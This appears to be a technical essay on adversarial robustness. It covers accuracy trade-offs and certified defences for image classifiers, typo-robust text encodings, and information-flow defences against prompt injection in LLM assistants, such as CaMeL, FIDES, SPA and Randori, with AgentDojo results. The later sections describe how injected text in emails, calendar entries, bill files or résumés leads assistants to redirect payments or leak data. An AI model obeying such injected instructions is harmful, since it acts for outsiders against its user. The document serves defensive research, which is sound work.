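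With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature gives almost no information about the label. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. If an adversary moves every weak feature by 0.06 toward the wrong label, the mean becomes −0.03y and the sign is right 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign, and a rule that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

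Combining the two kinds of features doesn't help. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an accuracy under attack of at most

δ · p/(1 − p),

which is 19δ when p = 0.95.

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The factor of 19 comes from inputs on which the strong and weak features disagree. Suppose an input's true label is +1, its strong feature is correct, and the adversary has reversed its weak features. It then looks exactly like an unaltered input with the label −1 and a wrong strong feature. Only 5% of unaltered inputs have a wrong strong feature, but after the attack 95% of inputs have a correct strong feature and reversed weak ones. A classifier that follows the strong feature on such an input is right under attack but wrong on the unaltered lookalike.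 Since the attacked inputs are 19 times as common, each percentage point of error on unaltered inputs allows at most 19 points of accuracy under attack.

As with the flagged word in the spam filter, accuracy falls because features that are easy to alter are also informative. Tsipras and colleagues think something similar happens with real images. In their experiments, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, apparently by discouraging the network from relying on accidental patterns, but lowered it with the full training sets. That drop fits their explanation, but it would also happen if adversarial training were simply an imperfect method.

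### Gaps between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off isn't inherent in real images. In four image datasets, they measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image and each test image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances they found.

| Collection | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual size of attack |
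|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (some ImageNet classes) | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

These figures leave out a handful of faulty images, such as duplicates with two different labels. The gaps are at least three times the usual attack size, so no attack of that size can turn one image in the collection into another that belongs to a different class.

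Yang and colleagues then prove that if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is correct on every image and stays correct under every change smaller than r. The classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. An image that an adversary changes by less than r is still less than r from its own class and, by the triangle inequality, more than 2r − r = r from every other class, so its label stays the same. For CIFAR-10, 2r = 0.212, so the classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.106, or 27 brightness levels, compared with the 8 usually tested.

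This is consistent with Tsipras and colleagues' theorem. The classes overlap in their distribution because the noise can take any value and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. Their adversary can also move each weak feature by the full distance between the two classes' averages.

However, a robust classifier may exist even if nobody can learn it from a limited number of examples. Finding the nearest class requires every image that belongs to each class, including images nobody has taken yet. A designer who has only a sample can find the nearest example instead, but a new photograph of a cat may be closer to a dog in the sample than to any of the cats. Yang and colleagues measured the distance from a test image to other classes but not to its own, so their results don't rule this out.

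Gaps in a sample can also exist without any pattern to learn. If 60,000 images of random static, each the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, were labelled by coin toss, any two would almost certainly differ by more than 0.9 in at least one value, so the gaps would be much larger than in CIFAR-10. Some classifier would label all 60,000 correctly and be very robust around them, but no classifier could predict the coin toss for a new image. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution.

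Their experiments confirm that learning is the difficulty. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified about 93% of the training images under attack but only 44% of the test images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was 84%, compared with 94% for an ordinary network, which scored 0% under the same attack. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, reduced the gap between training and test accuracy under attack for some training methods. With one of them, test accuracy under attack rose from 49% to 52%, and the gap fell from 43 points to 26.

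Later progress largely supports Yang and colleagues. The best CIFAR-10 network on a public leaderboard now has 94% accuracy on clean images and 75% under a demanding set of attacks. Both figures are much higher than those of the robust networks of 2020, so much of the accuracy loss seen then came from the training methods rather than the images.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is a way to get a guarantee from a classifier that is too complicated to analyse. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, begin with any image classifier f, called the base classifier. To classify an image x, they add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every brightness value, record the label that f outputs, and repeat this many times. The smoothed classifier g outputs the label that f is most likely to give:

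g(x) = the label ℓ with the highest probability that f(x + noise) = ℓ.

Let p_A be the probability of the most likely label and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g gives the same label to every image whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. The runner-up's probability is at most 1 − p_A, and substituting this bound gives the simpler radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

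The proof asks how badly the base classifier could behave, given only that it outputs "stop sign" for a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. When an adversary changes x by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ. The worst base classifier outputs "stop sign" where the moved cloud is thin compared with the original one. How thin it is depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the boundary of this worst classifier is a flat surface perpendicular to δ. For such a classifier, the share of copies labelled "stop sign" after the change is

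Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 size of the change and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a point. This share is greater than one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The radius is the largest that anyone can guarantee without knowing more about f.

Cohen and colleagues estimate p_A by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most likely label and another 100,000 to calculate a lower bound on its probability. The bound is too high at most 0.1% of the time. Suppose σ = 0.25 and f labels 99,000 of the 100,000 copies "stop sign". The lower bound on p_A is about 0.989, and Φ⁻¹(0.989) ≈ 2.29, so

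R ≈ 0.25 × 2.29 ≈ 0.57.

After a change of ℓ2 size 0.25, f still labels at least Φ(2.29 − 1) ≈ 90% of the noisy copies "stop sign". The guaranteed share falls to 61% after a change of 0.5 and to 50% at the radius, 0.57. A change of that size could alter one brightness value by 145 levels, or 1,000 values by 4 to 5 levels each.

More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise, as Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet show:

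| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A stays slightly below 1, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. The sampling is also slow. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 test images this way takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, and proposes training a second network to predict the outcome of the sampling.

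### How smoothing falls short of invariance

Strong non-manipulability requires the same output at both ends of every arrow. Smoothing guarantees this only for changes that start from a given image and stay within its radius. An adversary who changes the stop sign image above by 0.5 may reach an image whose radius is only 0.07, and a second small change can then alter the label. An adversary can also start from an image with a small radius.

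The guarantee is also probabilistic. If each calculation has a 0.1% chance of giving too large a radius, then on average up to 50 of 50,000 images could have a false certificate. More computation can reduce this chance but not eliminate it.

The guarantee applies only to the ideal classifier g, which nobody can compute exactly. In practice, the system classifies an image from a limited number of noisy copies and declines to answer if the most common label doesn't win clearly. Cohen and colleagues point out that an adversary can stay within the certified radius and reduce the correct label's share to just over half. g's label stays the same, but the system will often give no answer. The strong definition counts refusing to answer as an output, so under that definition the adversary has changed the output within the certified radius.

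The system sometimes gives no answer even without an adversary. With σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, it gave no answer for 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each image, and for 1% when it used 10,000.

### Accuracy of current classifiers

RobustBench, the most widely used leaderboard for robust image classifiers, tests networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four automated attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares RobustBench's 186 networks with ordinary ones. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the strongest deterministic results for certified accuracy. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) compares certificates for ℓ∞ changes. The table combines their best results.

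| Images | Norm and size of change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 52.0% | 35.7% | 35.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 92.7% | – | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | 92.7% | – | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | – |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 57.0% | – | 41.2% |
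| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 41.0% | – | 22.4% |

The leaderboard's newest network dates from 2024. Bunzel finds that robust networks are still substantially less accurate on clean images. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, about 6 and 12 points higher than the networks most robust to ℓ∞ changes. Part of this gap exists because the best ordinary classifiers have better designs. When Bunzel compared the 30 robust ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of the same design, the average gap was 8.5 points. The gap is smallest for weak attacks. For ℓ2 changes of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the best robust network is slightly more accurate on clean images than an ordinary network of similar design.

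Figures for accuracy under attack depend on how good the attacks are. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports tests of ImageNet networks on a sample of 1,000 images, using both AutoAttack and a single attack method run for 100 steps. For the eleven networks from Swin-B to ConvNeXt-S in its robustness ranking, accuracy was 2 to 6 points lower under AutoAttack than under the single method. A new attack might lower it further.

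Certificates remove this doubt, but the networks that have them are much less accurate. In the 2025 comparison, the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 is 35.3%, less than half the accuracy under attack of the leaderboard's most robust network. The certified networks also misclassify about half of the unaltered images.

Hu and colleagues' certificates come from the design of the network, not from sampling. As in Leino and colleagues' network with a rejection option, the scores can change only so fast, so a small change to the image can't overturn a label with a large enough lead over the runner-up. In Hu and colleagues' network, every layer is 1-Lipschitz, meaning it never increases the ℓ2 distance between two inputs, and the lead shrinks by at most √2 times the size of the change to the image. If "cat" scores 0.9 and the runner-up, "dog", scores 0.6, the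 label is safe against any change smaller than 0.3/√2 ≈ 0.21. The guarantee is deterministic and takes only one pass through the network to compute.

Earlier networks of this kind were too small to do well on ImageNet, partly because keeping each layer 1-Lipschitz took a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues found a training method that needs less, and certified accuracy kept rising as they enlarged the network to two billion parameters. For ℓ2 changes of size 1 on ImageNet, their certified accuracy was 22.4%, below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reached with smoothing in 2019, although smoothing gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

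*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 76.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of size 3 in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute differences), compared with 29.2% for the best earlier smoothing method it lists. But the method replaces the network near each image with a linear approximation, so its figures are harder to interpret than figures from a proof about the network itself.

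These ℓ2 certificates cover only very small changes to each value if the adversary spreads the change over the whole image. A change of size 36/255 can alter every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by only 0.65 of a brightness level. On a 224-pixel ImageNet picture, even size 1 allows only 0.66 of a level per value. A network can therefore have good ℓ2 certificates and still be easy to attack in another norm. One network in the 2025 comparison has a certified accuracy of 70.6% for ℓ2 changes of 36/255, but its accuracy falls to 21.0% under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255. The ℓ2 size of those attacks can be 12 times as large.

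### Changes that people notice and classifiers ignore

A certificate is useful only if the changes it covers leave the correct answer the same. A large enough change can turn one digit into another, so a larger certified radius is not always better. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether robust classifiers had become insensitive to changes that alter the correct answer.

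The researchers used MNIST because it was the only image collection for which networks could resist fairly large changes. Their automated method takes a digit, such as a 3, and looks for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then makes the 3 more like that image, keeping the change within a permitted size. They made 100 altered digits this way for each norm they studied. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

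Forty people then each classified 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Permitted change | Method | Share of digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels on average when successful | Automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | Automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | Automated | 37% |
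| ℓ∞, 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

The researchers tested a network on the altered digits. Its certified accuracy was 87% for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples with changes of that size, the network output the original label 96% of the time, as expected from the certificate, but its output matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it matched their labels 12% of the time. The proof behind the certificate was correct, but the network's output had stayed the same when it should have changed.

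Networks without certificates had the same problem. On digits that people had relabelled after ℓ∞ changes of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time. A network trained to resist changes of that size never agreed with them. When the researchers trained a series of networks against larger and larger changes, agreement with people fell steadily. The experiment shows that such failures are easy to produce within the certified radius. It doesn't measure how often they occur in ordinary use, because the number of images is small and the person who altered digits by hand was trying to produce failures.

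Training doesn't prevent these errors, because the data contain almost no ambiguous digits. The digits in MNIST are centred, upright and nearly pure black and white. On such data, a classifier could undo any ℓ∞ change smaller than 0.5 by rounding every pixel to black or white. It would then recover the original digit even where a person would see a different one in the greys. Tramèr and colleagues call the features such a classifier relies on overly robust, because they predict the label well in the dataset and resist large changes but aren't what makes a digit a 3 or a 5.

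### Choosing the radius

The experiment shows that a high score at too large a radius can be evidence of error. Changes of up to 0.4, made by hand, altered people's answers for 88% of the randomly chosen digits. A classifier that always agreed with people would change its output on those digits too, so its measured accuracy under attack at that radius would be at most about 12%. A network can reach 87% accuracy on this measure only by getting many altered digits wrong.

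Setting the radius from the gaps between classes in a collection is also unsafe. The smallest gap Yang and colleagues found in MNIST is 0.737, which implies that a perfectly accurate classifier could resist changes of up to 0.37. Yet people relabelled between a fifth and a quarter of the digits after changes of 0.3. The gaps measure distances only between images in the collection, which omits many recognisable digits that lie between them.

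The radius for an image should be smaller than the smallest change that would alter its correct answer. A single radius for the whole collection must therefore be small enough for the image whose correct answer is easiest to change, which leaves other images exposed to larger changes that people would ignore. This is the earlier dilemma about actions that change the correct answer, applied to distances.

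Even changes of equal size to the same image can have very different effects. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using an ℓ2 change of size 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A classifier that is robust to every change of size 19 must give the pineapple image the same label as the goldfinch image, but one that is robust only to smaller changes may be fooled by imperceptible noise. The same problem arises in any photograph of a small object, because covering the object changes few pixels.

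Solving this with a better measure of distance is as hard as solving the original classification problem. Suppose a measure always put images with the same correct label closer together than images with different labels. A classifier with one example for each label could then label any new image correctly by finding the nearest example.

Designers have to choose an imperfect norm and a cautious radius. The usual ℓ∞ sizes for photographs, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, appear to be too small to change the correct answer, but not by a wide margin. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people about CIFAR-10 images, and that a pattern of size 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain, another ImageNet class. Some researchers had nevertheless tried to make CIFAR-10 classifiers robust to changes of 32/255.

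A smaller radius reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Even MNIST networks trained against changes smaller than 0.1 agreed with people less often on the altered digits than an ordinary network did. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data improved agreement, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary one. Designers can at least check a proposed radius as Tramèr and colleagues did, by asking people to label images deliberately altered within it. Random changes of the same size would be a poor substitute because they rarely alter what people see.

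## Text classifiers and assistants that read untrusted text

For text, a designer can often list the adversary's actions instead of choosing a radius. Typos are the simplest of these actions and have fooled both hate-speech detectors and spam filters.

### One code for similar words

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) presents a defence against an adversary who can make one typo in every word. The adversary can insert, delete or replace a letter, or swap two neighbouring letters, but can't alter a word's first or last letter. Even "the movie was miserable" has more than 431 million altered versions under these rules.

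The defence replaces each word with a code and classifies the codes, so it is a kind of canonical form. A misspelling gets the code of a word it could have come from. If a misspelling could have come from two words, the output is guaranteed not to change only if both words share a code.

Suppose a vocabulary has four words, "at", "aunt", "abet" and "about". The misspelling "aut" could come from "at" or "aunt", "aet" from "at" or "abet", "abnt" from "aunt" or "abet", and "abot" from "abet" or "about". "At" and "about" have no typo in common, but each shares one with "abet", so all four words lie in one connected component. Full invariance requires a single code for all four, so a classifier can no longer tell "at" from "about".

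As an alternative, Jones and colleagues split components into smaller groups and accept that some typos will change a word's code. A misspelling that could come from several words gets the code of the most common one. Suppose "at" makes up 60% of the occurrences of these words, "about" 36%, "aunt" 3% and "abet" 1%.

| Grouping | Average number of codes an adversary can give a word | Chance of confusion | Weighted cost |
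|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 1.00 | 0.509 | 0.853 |
| "At", "aunt" and "abet" together, "about" alone | 1.01 | 0.076 | 0.730 |
| Each word alone | 1.06 | 0 | 0.742 |

The chance of confusion is the probability that a random word differs from a second word drawn at random from the words that share its code. The last column adds 0.7 times the number of codes to 0.3 times the chance of confusion, using the weights from Jones and colleagues. The middle grouping has the lowest total. Only "abet" is unsafe under it, because its misspelling "abot" gets the code for "about".

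Jones and colleagues built codes for 100,000 common words and used them with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The next table gives average accuracy on six tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2% | at most 6.6% |
| BERT trained on random typos as well | 83.1% | at most 12.2% |
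| Typo corrector, then BERT | 78.2% | at most 35.3% |
| One code per connected component | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Smaller groups | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The figures for performance under attack come from a limited automated search for the first three methods, while those for the two coding methods cover every permitted typo. Most sentences have only a few possible encodings, so the researchers could test them all.

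Full invariance lowers clean accuracy by 13.5 points here. Accuracy with the component codes still falls by 2.7 points under attack, because some test words are outside the vocabulary. The smaller groups give higher accuracy both with and without an attack. This can happen because the adversary's actions are one-way. The adversary can turn a word into a misspelling but can't then make a second typo in it. If the adversary could make any number of typos, "at" could become any string that starts with "a" and ends with "t", and all words with the same first and last letters would have to share one code.

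Exact invariance reduced accuracy much less when the adversary could only rearrange the letters inside a word. Each word can then be encoded as its first letter, its inner letters in alphabetical order, and its last letter. No rearrangement changes this code, but "form" and "from" have the same code. With these codes, BERT's accuracy was 81.4% with or without an attack. BERT alone scored 86.2% without an attack and at most 15.7% with one. When there was no attack, using the codes lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points for film reviews but by 9.7 points for one of the tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another, where a single word may matter more.

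These accuracies come from BERT, which is weak by current standards. A designer can replace it with a newer model and keep the guarantee, because the codes don't depend on the model. A better model might also use the surrounding words to tell whether a code stands for "form" or "from". Jones and colleagues suggested using context to choose the codes themselves, but then a typo in one word could change the code of another.

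Assigning codes to words is suited to an adversary who edits words. Jones and colleagues expected the method to extend easily to synonyms but thought added sentences would be harder to handle. An adversary who writes a whole email can replace any text with any other, so the only classifiers it can't manipulate are those that give every email the same output.

### Noninterference

A system with several outputs can still make some of them independent of what the adversary writes. For example, an assistant might use a language model to carry out a user's requests with tools, such as programs that read and send email. Anyone can email the user, and the model may follow instructions in the email as if the user had given them, which security researchers call prompt injection. An invariant assistant would ignore the email completely, but a designer may only need to stop the email from changing the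 assistant's actions.

Goguen and Meseguer defined this kind of protection, called noninterference, in 1982. SRI, whose computer science laboratory developed the theory, says it provided a formal basis for military security policies. Purdue University's lecture notes, *Noninterference*, define it for a computer with several users. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if deleting the first group's commands from any sequence of commands never changes what the second group sees.

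For an assistant, let t be the trusted part of the input, such as the user's request, and let u be the text that outsiders wrote. Let O(t, u) be the output we want to protect. Noninterference requires

O(t, u) = O(t, nothing) for every t and u.

For any two outside texts u and u′, O(t, u) and O(t, u′) both equal O(t, nothing), so O(t, u) = O(t, u′). This is the strong definition of non-manipulability for an action set that contains every replacement of u. Each trusted input t has its own connected component, so the protected output can depend on t but not on u.

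A language model makes random choices, so the equality applies to the probability of each output. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a version of this equality in *The LLMbda Calculus* for every assistant written in a small programming language they designed, and a computer has checked the proof. Their version lets outside text affect whether the program finishes, so it is slightly weaker than invariance if we count failing to finish as an output.

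### Keeping outside text away from the choice of actions

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed building an assistant from two language models. A privileged model reads the user's request and chooses the actions, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. When the quarantined model writes a summary, the privileged model receives only a name for it, such as "$email-summary-1". The privileged model can then use that name to have an ordinary program display or send the summary.

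This protects the choice of actions but not the values they use. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to send Bob a document. The quarantined model has to extract Bob's address from meeting notes, so someone who can write in the notes can redirect the document, even though the assistant takes exactly the steps the user wanted.

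CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this by recording where each value came from. The privileged model first writes the whole plan as a short program. If the user wants to send Bob a reminder, and Bob's address is in the latest email, the program has three steps:

1. Fetch the latest email.
2. Ask the quarantined model to find Bob's address in it.
3. Send the reminder to that address.

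The software that runs the program marks the email as untrusted, and therefore also the address taken from it. Before the third step, it checks that the recipient is trusted. If the address isn't already known, the assistant can ask the user to approve it. Willison worries that users who see many such questions will start approving everything.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that also labels values as trusted or untrusted. A value derived from several others is untrusted if any of them is. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES chooses its actions one at a time. An ordinary assistant adds each email to the conversation that determines its next action, so every later choice becomes untrusted. FIDES stores the email in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, so the email can't affect the next choice.

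Sometimes the right action depends on the text. A user may want the assistant to create a calendar event if one of three emails asks for a meeting. FIDES can have the quarantined model answer yes or no, and show the planning model only the answer. An adversary who controls the answer can choose between two courses of action but can't introduce a third. This limits the adversary's influence to one bit, which is a weaker guarantee than noninterference.

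*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives another example. A user asks the assistant to email today's schedule to a manager, but an outsider may have written some of the calendar entries. The next table shows what outsiders can and can't change in each example when the assistant separates planning from outside text.

| Request | Outside text can't change | Outside text can change |
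|---|---|---|
| Email today's schedule to my manager | The actions and the recipient | The body of the email |
| Summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague | The actions and the recipient | The summary, which might even be empty |
| Create an event if an email asks for a meeting | The two possible courses of action | Which one the assistant takes, and the details of the event |
| Send a reminder to the address in my latest email | The actions | The address, unless a rule blocks it |

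The content of a summary is therefore not protected. A designer can forbid the assistant to send anything untrusted, but then it can't send the summary. The summary also has to keep the untrusted label of its source. In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a summary of an untrusted email stays untrusted, so an adversary can't use the quarantined model to turn untrusted text into trusted text.

The same kind of labels can mark private data and stop the assistant from sending it to outsiders. For private data, FIDES guarantees less than noninterference. It blocks direct copying, but an outsider who sees which tools the assistant uses may still learn something about the data. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive here, because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the assistant has read private data.

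Mistakes in tracking can also weaken the protection. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL marks a variable as secret only if the program actually changes it. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" unless the user's bank balance is high. If the balance is high, the variable keeps its old value and its public label, which reveals that the balance is high. The software has to account for what the program would have done with other data, because noninterference compares different runs.

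### Tasks completed with and without protection

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks in four simulated settings and includes attacks hidden in the data that the assistant reads. Costa and colleagues ran FIDES and an ordinary assistant with the language model GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks each completed without attacks. The checks are rules that block risky actions based on untrusted or private data.

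| Assistant | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack (workplace chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary assistant and 21 against FIDES. Adding checks reduced both counts to zero. These counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues thought the benchmark had misjudged, including attacks that changed only the wording of some text, which FIDES isn't designed to prevent.

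Hiding text in variables therefore greatly reduces the number of tasks lost to the checks, except among the travel tasks, where many actions were permitted even after the assistant had read untrusted text. Part of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty with variables. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with the checks on when it used OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two newer models. Without its checks, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 with MiMo-v2.5. With the checks, it completed 18 with each model. They report a similar drop for TypeGuard, which enforces comparable rules, from 15 to 8 of 21 Slack tasks.

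Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, extends the protection to assistants that store information between requests. For example, on Monday an assistant might save an invoice that contains a criminal's account number, and on Tuesday the user might ask it to pay the invoice. SPA stores the label with the invoice, so the account number is still untrusted on Tuesday. SPA also writes a complete plan for each request before using any tool, and never revises the plan.

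SPA completed 53.0% of AgentDojo's original tasks without tracking where data came from and 29.0% with tracking. Attacks succeeded in 4 of 949 runs without tracking and in none with it. Fixing the plan alone therefore stopped nearly all of these attacks, while adding tracking stopped the last four but lowered task completion by 24 percentage points. This comparison may understate tracking's usefulness. Garby and colleagues report that 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking tests need an action that the user's task would never involve. A fixed plan normally blocks those, but an adversary who only wants to change the account number in a planned payment doesn't need a new action.

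A fixed plan can also let the adversary choose the actions. In one banking task, the user asks the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions. Twice, CaMeL without checks wrote a program that could use any of its tools, depending on what the file said, and the attack succeeded even though the program never changed.

The drop in completed tasks resembles an invariant classifier's loss of accuracy, because outsiders often supply information that the assistant needs. For example, a bill has to come from the company requesting payment. In SPA's tests with tracking, about 53% of runs ended because the plan broke a rule, typically by using untrusted data in an action that required trusted data.

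Garby and colleagues' own assistant, Randori, recovers some of these tasks by letting the planning model declare particular outside data trustworthy before the assistant reads it. It completed between 31 and 36 of 48 banking runs, depending on the model, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. When the researchers removed this option for two models, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 and from 31 to 26, and no attack succeeded. The option is a deliberate exception to noninterference, so its safety depends on which data the planning model declares trustworthy.

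Designers are also applying the approach to other software, such as *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for AI agents that controls information flow.

### When noninterference is too strict

Some assistants have to reveal private data in response to outside text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with the user's availability. Noninterference would forbid this, because it requires that nothing an outsider receives depend on the user's data.

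Dongol instead compares the assistant with a reference version that has the same plan and checks, but whose language model never follows instructions in outside text. The assistant is secure if outsiders can learn nothing about the user's data from it that they couldn't learn from the reference version. If the model follows an email's instruction to send the calendar, no new information leaks, because an ordinary meeting request would have produced the same reply. If it also sends a password reset code, the assistant is not secure.

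Dongol proves that an assistant is secure in this sense if software permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could use, no later than the moment the assistant first reads outside text. The theorem covers an outsider who sees the content and order of the assistant's messages. The proof assumes that each injected instruction triggers a single action and that the times at which the model obeys are fixed in advance. Withdrawing the tools later isn't enough, because the model can act on the outside text before it loses them.

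If sending is one of the tools the assistant has lost, it then can't send a reply after reading an email. Dongol's test doesn't count this loss, because the reference version has the same restriction. An assistant that can't do anything passes the test, just as a constant classifier is invariant, so a designer has to check usefulness separately.

A user could instead approve each message, but whether the assistant is then secure depends on what an outsider can observe. Suppose the user approves the exact text of one reply, and an injected instruction tries to send a private value first. The software allows this only if the value is identical to the approved reply. The same reply arrives either way, so an outsider who sees only the messages learns nothing. But if the two are identical, the reply arrives one step early, and an outsider who can time it learns the private value.

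### Systems that judge the text itself

A spam filter can't use this kind of separation, because it has to classify the text the adversary wrote. Under noninterference, it would have to give spam and legitimate mail the same label whenever the trusted information was the same. Running the filter as a quarantined model protects the rest of the system from the message, but the spammer can still get the filter to mislabel it.

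Separation can at least stop one person's text from affecting how another person is judged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that ranks job applicants. If one model reads all the résumés together, text in one résumé can raise its own ranking or discredit other applicants. They propose giving each résumé to a separate model, which returns only a score or a few fixed facts, such as years of experience. Applicant i's score is then s(rᵢ), where rᵢ is that applicant's résumé, so no other résumé can change it.

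Applicants can still raise their own scores, which pushes others down the ranking. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an applicant could also do this with a particularly good-looking résumé. But an employer can check a claimed degree more easily than an unexplained high score.

A similar design limits the influence of each product review. A separate model reads each review and answers fixed questions, such as whether the product is easy to use, and an ordinary program counts the answers. If the answer is yes for six of ten reviews, changing one review can move the count only to five or seven. Someone who writes many of the reviews can still determine the result.

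Assistants face the spam filter's problem when the user asks them to act on a document's instructions. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user asked the assistant to pay a bill as a text file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was of the same kind. The correct payment depends on the file, so an assistant that ignores its contents can't do the task. An assistant that refused only the false bills would have to judge from the text whether each bill is genuine.
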